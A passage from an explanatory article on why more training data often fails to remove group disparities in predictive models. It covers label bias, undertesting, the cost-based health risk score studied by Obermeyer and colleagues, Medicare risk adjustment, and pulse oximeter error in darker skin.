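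Across 30 such combinations, amplification averaged 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. LeNet narrowed the gap, but its overall accuracy was poor. Wider versions of ResNet-18 had amplification close to 1, while stopping training early increased amplification. Most of Hooker's examples of harmful design choices involved groups with little data, but here design choices affected the gap even though the groups were the same size.

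Bell and Sagun found the same effect in photographs of people. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces, with the same number of images and the same mix of ages for each racial group. The model did worst on faces that annotators had labeled as Black, and the gap with all but one of the other groups was wider than when they trained a separate model for each group. Joint training had the opposite effect for faces labeled as white, making the model's results relatively better than separate training would predict.

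Equal numbers of images had not been enough, but adding images of Black faces until that group had about 1.6 times as many as each of the others narrowed its gap with every other group. Showing the model the existing images of Black faces twice as often also helped, but less.

### Data from other hospitals

When a hospital runs out of its own patient records, it may add records from elsewhere. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes the tradeoff this creates. The extra records reduce the error that comes from having too few examples, but they also bring distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the patients the model will serve, which can make the model worse.

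Shen and colleagues used a model to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. They trained it on 1,500 patients from one hospital, added 1,500 from another, and tested it on 400 patients from the first. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

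Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and racial mix did not reliably predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another. Performance was more closely related to how easily a second model could tell the two hospitals' records apart, although the correlation was only −0.30. At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC to 0.855, but adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

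Better overall results did not always mean smaller gaps. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups from 33 to 5 percentage points. At hospital 199, doing the same widened the difference from 20 to 45 points, and the worst-served group's accuracy fell from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the conflicting results, so these figures are weak evidence about how added data affect gaps.

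Combining sites to match the population's demographics does not solve the problem either. Borza and colleagues developed a method for choosing sites whose combined data is representative. They found that more representative datasets frequently produced models with larger gaps, and that over-sampling an under-represented group could increase the bias against it. One possible cause is a low rate of illness in the group. Adding more of its members can then make the model less likely to predict illness, so it misses more of the people who are ill.

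### Missing people and wrong labels

The studies above each change one thing about the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared several possible causes of gaps on the same seven datasets. They either removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or kept the group and changed some of its positive labels to negative, and they left the test data unaltered. The table covers six of their eight comparisons and shows the gap, in percentage points, in the share of positive cases that the model correctly identified.

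| Prediction task and groups | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, married and unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No reoffending, white and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
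| Skin tumors, lighter and darker skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the disadvantaged group significantly widened the gap only for women, in the income and X-ray data, and it narrowed the gap for unmarried people. In nearly every case, changing a fifth of the positive labels had at least as large an effect as removing the whole group. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasize under-representation in training data.

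The comparison depends on how realistic the changes are. A real dataset might lack most of a group but have few wrong labels, or the reverse. Five of the datasets are tables, and the results shown for them come from simple linear models, which have little capacity to learn a separate pattern for each group. A more flexible model might depend more on having examples from each group. The researchers also warn against using their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest that developers with little reliable data on a disadvantaged group use it first to test the model, since they could otherwise miss a gap.

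The third factor in the comparison was proxies, inputs that reveal which group a person belongs to. A model can use them to learn the errors in one group's labels and repeat those errors only for that group. In the income data, the other inputs revealed a person's sex very reliably, and changing women's labels greatly widened the gap. In the employment data, the inputs revealed much less about race, and the same change had little effect. With the most revealing inputs removed from the income data, wrong labels widened the gap less.

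They also tested whether including a group helps when a fifth of its positive labels are wrong. In six of the eight comparisons, the gap was smaller on average when they left the group out of the training data. Most of these differences were well within the variation between training runs, but the result was clearer for unmarried people in the income data, where leaving them out narrowed the gap by 13 points.

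## What happens when the added data carry biased labels?

Ceccon and colleagues made the labels wrong on purpose, so they still had the original ones to test against. Developers usually have only one set of labels, which they use both to train a model and to check it.

The survey behind the diabetes example is an exception, because it gave everyone a blood test and also asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict only the doctor's diagnosis, using age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. They compared its estimates with a fuller label that also counted the blood test results. The estimates were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may have less access to a doctor. Including race had removed the systematic error in the first diabetes model, but it did not do so in this one. Surveying more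 people wouldn't remove the error either, as long as the label came only from doctors' diagnoses.

### Three ways a label can be biased

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give label bias a formal definition. If Ỹ is the recorded label and Y* is the outcome of interest, a dataset has label bias when, for some group g,

P(Ỹ = Y* | member of g) ≠ P(Ỹ = Y* | not a member of g)

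Under this formula, labels are biased when they are correct more often for one group than for others. The formula therefore misses some labeling errors that differ between groups. Suppose the records miss 10 ill people in every 100 members of one group, and wrongly list 10 healthy people as ill in every 100 members of another. The labels are 90% correct in both groups, so the formula shows no bias. But a model trained on them would learn to underestimate risk in the first group and overestimate it in the second.

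No calculation on the dataset alone can reveal label bias, because the dataset usually lacks Y*, the true value the label is meant to record. Whether a label is biased also depends on what the user wants to measure. A column that records who earns more than $50,000 is a good label for predicting income, but it may be badly biased as a measure of skill if employers pay women less than equally skilled men.

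Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of label bias. A construct gap arises when developers record something other than what they want to know, such as when a hospital uses the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient is. Data on reoffending have the same problem because they usually record arrests, and people can offend without being arrested. Label measurement bias arises when developers record the right quantity with an instrument that is less accurate for some groups, as pulse oximeters are for people with darker skin. Human labeling bias comes from the people who judge each example. They cite a study in which people with more sexist attitudes were less likely to notice gender bias in image search results.

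These kinds can overlap. A company that uses past promotions to measure ability has a construct gap, and its labels also reflect managers' judgments about whom to promote.

### A thousand records and a million

An invented example shows how more data affect a model trained on biased labels. Patients with a certain set of symptoms have a 30% chance of a disease in both group A and group B. The records are correct for group A, but 20% of the ill patients in group B are recorded as healthy, so the recorded rate in group B is 24%. A model that receives each patient's group as an input will estimate the risk from these recorded rates. The table shows the range that would contain its estimate for 95% of training sets.

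| Records from each group | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% to 32.8% | 21.4% to 26.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 29.9% to 30.1% | 23.9% to 24.1% |
| True risk | 30% | 30% |

More records make the estimate for group B more precise, but they bring it closer to 24%, not to the true risk. Suppose doctors treat everyone with an estimated risk above 25%. With 1,000 records, sampling error would push group B's estimate above that threshold a little more than a fifth of the time, and doctors would then treat its patients. With a million records, this practically never happens. A test set with the same labels would not reveal the error, because it also records 24% of group B as ill.

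The result changes if the model has no data on group membership and can't infer it from other inputs. With equal numbers of records, it would estimate 27% for everyone, which is too low but the same for both groups. If the developer then collected more records from group B until it made up 80% of the training set, the estimate would fall to 25.2% for everyone, making the model less accurate for both groups.

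Most real inputs reveal something about group membership, and wrong labels did more harm in Ceccon and colleagues' tests when the inputs revealed it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), which analyzes models that assess applicants, calculates how much of the labels' bias a model inherits in such cases. In the medical example, the labels differ by 6 percentage points. If the inputs make it 80% likely that a typical member of group B belongs to B, and 20% likely that a typical member of group A does, the model's estimates would be 25.2% and 28.8%. The model would therefore inherit 3.6 of the 6 points.

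### Collecting labels where the model needs them

Li and colleagues tested what happens when developers collect more data specifically to reduce a gap between groups. They used active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects the next example for someone to label. Some methods select the examples the model is least certain about. Others are also designed to reduce the gap, for example by sampling more often from the group with worse results. All of them assume the new labels are correct.

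The first experiment used 1994 census data on income. About a third of the men but only a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000. To simulate an outcome such as economic contribution, the researchers randomly picked women with low recorded incomes and changed their labels to positive until the rate for women matched the rate for men. They never used these changed labels in training. The training set started with 10 labeled people, half of them women, and grew by one person at a time up to 200. The researchers repeated this on 10 random splits of the data.

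With a method called fair active learning, the model was more accurate for women than for men on the recorded labels, and the gap narrowed as the model gained data. On the simulated true outcome, it was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. The model also found a larger share of the positive cases among women at first on the recorded labels, and that gap closed after about 80 new labels. On the simulated true outcome, it found a smaller share among women from the start, and the gap widened as labels were added.

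The base rates explain much of this. A model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right for 90% of them on the recorded labels, but for only 67% on the simulated outcome. For men, the same prediction would be right 67% of the time on both. Women therefore look easier to predict on the recorded labels, and a method that samples from the group with lower accuracy would collect more data on men.

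The second experiment used 1,471 Twitter posts, some of them in African American English. About 10 crowd workers from a pool of 170 had labeled each post as offensive or not. For each post's biased label, Li and colleagues used the answer from the labeler with the largest accuracy gap between dialects. For the true label, they used an earlier majority vote by at least three workers, who were told to consider the post's context and not just its words. Training started with 10 labels and added 10 at a time, up to about 600.

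When scored against the biased labels, the model was more accurate for posts in African American English, and the gap shrank towards zero as the model got more data. But when scored against the majority vote, it was less accurate for those posts, and the gap widened. In both experiments, the method that looked fairest of the five on the recorded labels could be the least fair on the true labels, so a developer who relied on the recorded labels might choose the least fair method.

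These results show what can happen, but not how often. The income outcome is simulated, and the labels in the Twitter experiment are a deliberate worst case, since few projects would rely on the most biased person available for every post. In the income simulation, Li and colleagues also chose which women to relabel at random, so nothing in the records sets those women apart. Even a model trained on the simulated outcome would have missed many of them, so biased training labels are not the only source of the true gap. Both experiments stopped at a few hundred labels. Li and colleagues conclude that methods for collecting data should account for label bias, not that collecting data is useless.

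### Patients who never get the test

In medicine, labels often come from tests that doctors chose to order, and developers usually label untested patients as not having the disease. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines when this practice creates a gap between groups. It calls a group undertested if its members are less likely to be tested than members of another group with the same risk of disease. Adding records won't help if doctors keep ordering tests the same way, because the new records will also label untested patients as healthy.

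Undertesting doesn't always produce a gap. If two groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same risk for given symptoms, a model that uses only symptoms can't distinguish the groups and performs equally well for both. This happens in the example above when the model estimates 27% for everyone.

Chang and colleagues used simulated patients to study groups that differ in risk or symptoms. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, more undertesting widened the performance gap. When they undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap in AUC stayed at or below 0.01, even when they missed nearly all of its cases, because that group had few cases. A gap could also arise when the groups had the same risk but different symptoms. For example, if doctors decide whom to test based on symptoms typical of men, they will miss some women at high risk while testing others at lower risk.

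AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model could have the same AUC for every group and still underestimate risk for an undertested group. This matters whenever doctors act on a fixed risk threshold.

The researchers also looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of records from a Boston hospital. They compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Testing rates differed significantly for most of the common tests they checked, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays, and every significant difference was a lower rate for Black patients. This doesn't prove undertesting, because the two groups may have needed the tests at different rates. If it is undertesting, a model trained on the records could make it worse, because doctors who trust a low risk score will order even fewer tests.

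### When extra variables hurt

Chen and colleagues recommended recording new information about each person to reduce the noise in predictions. That advice assumes that the labels are correct. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a variable can make a model better at predicting the recorded label but worse at predicting the true outcome.

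The main example is a tool that uses predicted arrests to estimate future crime. Two people might each have four past arrests, but one lives where police catch half of all offenders and the other where they catch one in ten. The first person has probably committed about 8 offenses and the second about 40, so the second is more likely to offend again. But behavior changes over time, while heavy policing tends to persist, so the first person may still be more likely to be arrested again. In that case, a model that knows the neighborhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but anyone who reads its score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that the first person is more likely to offend.

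The paper gives a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, X the variables already in the model and Z the extra one. If both models predict the recorded label as well as their inputs allow, then

mean squared error with Z − mean squared error without Z = E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

where both errors are measured on the true outcome and Ŷ is the prediction of the model that includes Z. The first term on the right is the amount by which Z spreads out the predictions for people who are alike on X. It can't be negative, so it always counts against adding the variable. The second term is positive only if those changes in the predictions go in the same direction as the true outcome. If they go the opposite way, or bear no relation to it, adding Z makes the model worse. When the recorded label differs from the truth only by independent random error, this problem doesn't arise and more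 information generally helps.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied this to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later crimes. When they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, a model using age and past arrests predicted crime better than one that also included whether the arrest took place in such an area. When they assumed a strong enough link in the opposite direction, the model that included the area did better. The arrest data can't show which assumption is right.

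Their second example included a measure of the true outcome. They used synthetic records modeled on real patients to train two models to predict medical costs, one with 150 variables and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details such as race. The model with fewer variables identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the care program had.

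### Looking for a second label

A developer who suspects label bias needs something to compare the labels with. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, show that a second label can be used for this even if it is imperfect, as long as its errors don't depend on the group. In their simulations, a model trained on a biased label looked equally well calibrated for both groups when tested on that label. Testing it on a second, unbiased label revealed a difference in calibration between the groups, although less clearly when the second label was noisier. A test that finds no difference may therefore have used a label that is too noisy. The researchers leave open how to detect the bias without an unbiased label.

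Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people if measuring it for everyone costs too much. The sample may be too small to train a model, but it could still help developers decide which variables to include.

Some newer methods try to work without clean labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies models that outline objects in images, where annotators may draw the outlines less carefully for one group. Its method finds places where the model's confident predictions differ from its training labels, then estimates how common these suspected errors are in each group and their direction. The method reduced gaps between groups on datasets with both artificial and real label bias. However, it works only if the developer correctly identifies which group has the cleaner labels, and Li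 and colleagues' experiments show that performance figures can easily suggest the wrong group.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* changes the model's inputs rather than the labels. It represents applicants by their scores on interpretable criteria, which should reveal less about their gender than a general-purpose summary of the application. This limits how much bias the model can learn from the labels, but it doesn't recover the true outcome.

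### Asking patients about their pain

Sometimes a better label is available. In the United States, Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. One explanation is that causes outside the knee, such as stress, add to their pain. Another is that the standard grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, overlooks some of the damage.

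A team of US researchers trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported. The data covered 4,172 people who had arthritis or were at high risk of it, and the team set aside 1,295 of them for testing. On average, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same grade from radiologists, the difference was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the gap. Among patients with the same score from the network, the difference was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%.

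Radiologists produced one score and a network produced the other, so the label is not the only difference between them. But a similar network trained to predict the radiologist's grade reproduced it closely, so training on reported pain instead of grades is probably responsible for most of the improvement. Neither score predicts an individual's pain well. The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain between patients, and the radiologist's grade explained 10%.

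The network may also have relied on patterns unrelated to knee damage. Dartmouth Health describes a later study in which researchers trained networks on X-rays from the same project to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, although a knee can't show either habit. The networks must have used other patterns in the images, which could include differences between clinics or X-ray machines.

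The pain researchers had checked for some of these patterns. Their score still predicted pain after they adjusted for the clinic, body mass index, drinking habits and other factors. They also trained the network on four of the project's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network's score accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the radiologist's grade. These results make it unlikely that the network relied only on shortcuts, but all five sites belonged to one project, and the researchers called for tests in independent populations. They also couldn't show whether patients would benefit if surgeons used the new score.

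The team then tested whether the diversity of the training data mattered by training one network without any Black patients and five others on sets of the same size that included them. The network trained without Black patients accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologist's grade did. The others averaged a little under half, or 4.9 times as much as the grade. Changing the label therefore helped even with no Black patients in the training set, and including them roughly doubled the share of the gap the network accounted for.

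## Why could more patients not fix the cost-based health risk score?

In the knee study, researchers changed the label from a radiologist's grade to the patient's report of pain. The best-known case of a badly chosen label is a risk score that US hospitals and insurers use to select patients with complex health needs for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could examine the score unusually closely because they had its inputs, predictions and label, as well as the patients' later health records.

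### How the score selected patients

"High-risk care management" programs give patients dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Because these programs are expensive, health systems use the score to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, software tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The software takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. Doctors of patients above the 55th percentile received a summary of each patient's records and decided whether the program would help.

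The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. All of them had insurance, so a lack of insurance could not explain any difference in their care.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
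| Next year's cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs were nearly the same, so the score was well calibrated for both groups on the label it was built to predict. But at the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

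Black and White patients with equal costs can differ in how ill they are because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than care for those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Simple averages would have hidden the lower spending because Black patients had higher costs overall ($8,442 against $7,540). They also had more chronic conditions on average (1.9 against 1.2).

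Several things could explain the lower spending. Poorer patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave work or their children to see a doctor. Trust also seems to matter. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Adding more Black patients to the training data would not remove any of these causes.

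To measure the effect on enrollment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which shows how large the disparity was. A real score would probably raise the share less, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded after the score's prediction.

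### Two patients with the same illnesses

An invented example shows why more records would not help. Anna and Beth have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Last year Anna saw two specialists and had a planned operation. Beth, who struggles to get time off work, saw only her primary care doctor. People with records like Anna's cost an average of $12,000 in the following year, and people with records like Beth's cost an average of $9,000. The standard deviation of individual costs is $20,000 in both groups. The program accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000. The table shows the range that would contain the model's prediction for 95% of training sets.

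| Training records similar to each patient's | Prediction for Anna | Prediction for Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8,100 to $15,900 | $5,100 to $12,900 |
| 10,000 | $11,600 to $12,400 | $8,600 to $9,400 |
| 1,000,000 | $11,960 to $12,040 | $8,960 to $9,040 |

Sampling error gives Beth a little under a one-in-three chance of getting a place with 100 similar records, and practically no chance with 10,000 or more. The prediction that people like Beth cost about $9,000 is correct, and adding more of them to the training set would only confirm it. If the label were the number of chronic conditions, Anna and Beth would have the same value without any new records.

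Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because last year's costs and procedures distinguish Anna from Beth. This probably helps explain why Zanger-Tishler and colleagues selected more Black patients when they removed past costs and demographic details from a cost model's inputs.

### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's records, each with a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. They trained all three the same way on two thirds of the data, without race as an input, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model. The middle columns show this group's share of all patients' costs and conditions.

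| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The total-cost model used the same label as the commercial score but was trained on the hospital's own patients instead of national data. Its highest-risk group was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial score. The two figures cover different sets of patients, so the drop may mean little, but there is no sign that the new data helped.

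The researchers then contacted the score's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance, about 75 times as many as in the hospital study. The disparity remained: by one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

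This is close to a controlled experiment because only the label changed, so neither the number of patients nor their racial mix can explain the improvement. But the 84% probably overstates the gain, because a model trained partly on health will do better when the test also measures health. Blood pressure or laboratory results would make a more independent test. The result also comes from scoring past records, so it doesn't show that any patient received better care.

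A balanced dataset would not have removed the problem either. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared the same three labels using claims data from 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. They estimated how many examples a neural network would need to learn the records of high-risk patients in each group. When total cost defined high risk, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4, which suggests the label selected different kinds of patients in each group. When chronic conditions defined it, the estimates did not differ significantly, although a sample this small could miss a slight difference.

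### Is cost a fair target?

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the score, responded that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. That was true, and some users do want to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost a reasonable choice, because care programs aim partly to save money, and add that the whole industry made the same choice. The Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

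*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests that developers who care most about cost can keep it as the label and add a fairness requirement to the training objective. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) says that predicted spending can inform an insurer's prices and reserves but may be the wrong basis for choosing who gets additional care.

Total cost is a poor label even for an insurer that cares only about saving money. Care programs raise spending on primary care and help at home, and they save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so the insurer should predict avoidable costs instead. The model trained on avoidable costs found more of them than the total-cost model did (21.5% against 18.7%), and its highest-risk group included more Black patients. The chronic-conditions model found almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model.

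UnitedHealth also argued that the score was only one of many pieces of information, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. But the hospital's records show that doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

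Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the problem was in the tool or in how this hospital used it. The manufacturer's national analysis suggests that the scores had the same problem elsewhere, though doctors at other hospitals may have done more to correct it.

### Looking for a better measure of need

The number of chronic conditions isn't a neutral measure of need, because it gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which reanalyzes data from the study, also calls this measure imperfect. It finds that the cost label's error rates differed substantially between patients who were in the care program and those who were not. A score retrained on later records may therefore pick up errors that come from the program.

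None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the program. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, but that may not be true of someone whose illness nursing can't improve. Measuring benefit can create new problems. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, describe a lung cancer model that predicts how many years of life a patient would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, for reasons that include income and where they live, so the model may predict a smaller benefit for them even when their cancer risk is the same.

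Their review also describes a problem with the Framingham heart formula that more diverse data couldn't fix. The formula became more accurate across racial groups after researchers re-estimated its weights on such data, and some studies found that the original already predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients. But its label left out heart failure, which is more common among them, so doctors who used the formula to judge overall heart risk could underestimate theirs. A newer set of formulas, PREVENT, includes heart failure, and its developers report that it is suitably calibrated for Black patients without using race.

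A more serious objection is that a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this problem with diabetes. Switching from cost to diagnosed conditions may therefore replace one biased label with a less biased one.

However, this objection does not support using cost as the label. Black patients in the hospital study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9) despite being sicker, so doctors probably missed more of their illnesses. If so, the true difference in health at a given score was larger than the study measured, and the new label removed less of it than the 84% suggests.

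*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for a measure of need. The measure must not depend on the training label or the inputs used to build that label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must come from outside the model's data. If no available measure meets all three conditions, auditors should treat their result as provisional until they find one that does.

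Diagnosis counts meet these conditions poorly because the score already uses diagnoses as inputs. Laboratory results meet them better, but only for patients whom doctors chose to test. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that detailed health assessments could measure need directly, but that practical barriers prevent collecting them. These assessments would be new data, but of a different kind from insurance claims.

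### Medicare's payment formula

Some models have to use spending as the label. For example, Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays private plans based on the expected cost of each member's care. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) fitted a close copy of the payment formula to the records of 4.4 million people.

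The Medicare formula predicted $691 more per year than Medicare spent on the average Black member, and $1,088 more for the average Hispanic member. The hospital study also found lower spending on Black patients than their recorded illnesses would suggest. The cost-based score had learned to predict that lower spending, but the Medicare formula had not, perhaps because its inputs don't include past costs.

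Reitsma and colleagues estimated that payments for Black members would need to rise by a further $518 to match what their care would cost if they had the same access as White members, even though plans already seem to receive more than enough for these members. They tested two corrections. One refits the formula so that each group's average payment meets a chosen target. The other adds a fixed amount for every member of an underserved group and subtracts a smaller amount for each White member. Both reached the targets, and the formula still explained nearly as much of the variation in spending, with a drop of less than 0.1 percentage points from 12.7%.

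The targets come from a judgment about what Medicare ought to spend, and more spending records cannot provide that judgment. Higher payments would give plans a reason to enroll these members but would not guarantee that plans spend the money on the members' care.

### Regulators and insurers since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, within a day of the hospital study's publication. They asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or to stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They wrote that state law bars insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm. By then, the manufacturer was working with the researchers on a score that would predict several measures of health, and they hoped to introduce it in a later version.

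*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity. The cost-based score would pass any check that looks only for race among the inputs, and many checks of accuracy. Better Care Playbook's summary of research on health insurers lists comparing error rates between groups as one way to audit a model, and traces bias partly to groups that are under-represented in the data. But this score looks fair if the auditor measures errors against cost, and with better representation it would still be trained to predict cost. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

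*Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an algorithm as unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. This definition would catch the bias in the cost-based score, but only with a measure of need that is separate from the label.

By 2026, US state legislatures were moving from general AI laws to rules on health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) covers federal and state protections for patients when insurers use AI to decide whether to approve a treatment or pay a claim. A care-management score instead determines who hears about a program offering extra help. A patient with a low score may never learn that the program exists, and so has no refusal to appeal.

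## What does the pulse oximeter show about errors in measurement?

The cost records behind the health risk score were accurate, but cost was the wrong thing to measure. A pulse oximeter measures the right thing, the oxygen in a patient's blood, but it tends to read too high in people with darker skin. Using such readings as labels creates what Li and colleagues call label measurement bias. Hospital models can also take the readings as inputs, so the error can enter an AI system in two places.

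### From two beams of light to a percentage

A pulse oximeter usually clips onto a fingertip and shines red and infrared light through it, typically at wavelengths of 660 and 940 nanometers. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more of the red light when it has no oxygen and more of the infrared when it does. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the finger, so the light that gets through rises and falls. The device compares the size of this pulse with the steady baseline at each wavelength:

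R = (red pulse ÷ red baseline) ÷ (infrared pulse ÷ infrared baseline)

A higher R means less oxygen. The device converts R into a percentage using a calibration curve, which manufacturers obtain from experiments on healthy volunteers. As the volunteers' oxygen levels fall, researchers draw blood from an artery and measure its saturation, the share of hemoglobin that carries oxygen. Volunteers' oxygen levels can be lowered only so far, so manufacturers usually extrapolate the rest of the curve, according to Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*.

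Dividing by the baseline is meant to cancel out anything that doesn't pulse, but it doesn't fully cancel out skin pigment. It would if each lamp gave off a single wavelength, because melanin would then dim the pulse and the baseline by the same proportion, leaving R unchanged. But the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in these devices give off a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more. In dark skin, the red light that reaches the blood therefore contains a larger share of longer wavelengths, which hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. The red pulse shrinks, so R falls and the reading rises.

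A common textbook approximation of the curve is saturation = 110 − 25 × R. At a true saturation of 90%, R is 0.80 in light skin. If pigment lowers R to 0.68 at that same saturation, the device will show 93%.

Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, tested the effect of pigment on Hampshire pigs, which have both light and dark patches of skin. Comparing patches on the same animal rules out most other differences between individuals. In dark skin, the red signal and the device's output both responded less to changes in blood oxygen. The researchers used a sensor that picks up reflected light, so the size of the effect may differ for a fingertip clip on a person.

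### Hidden hypoxemia

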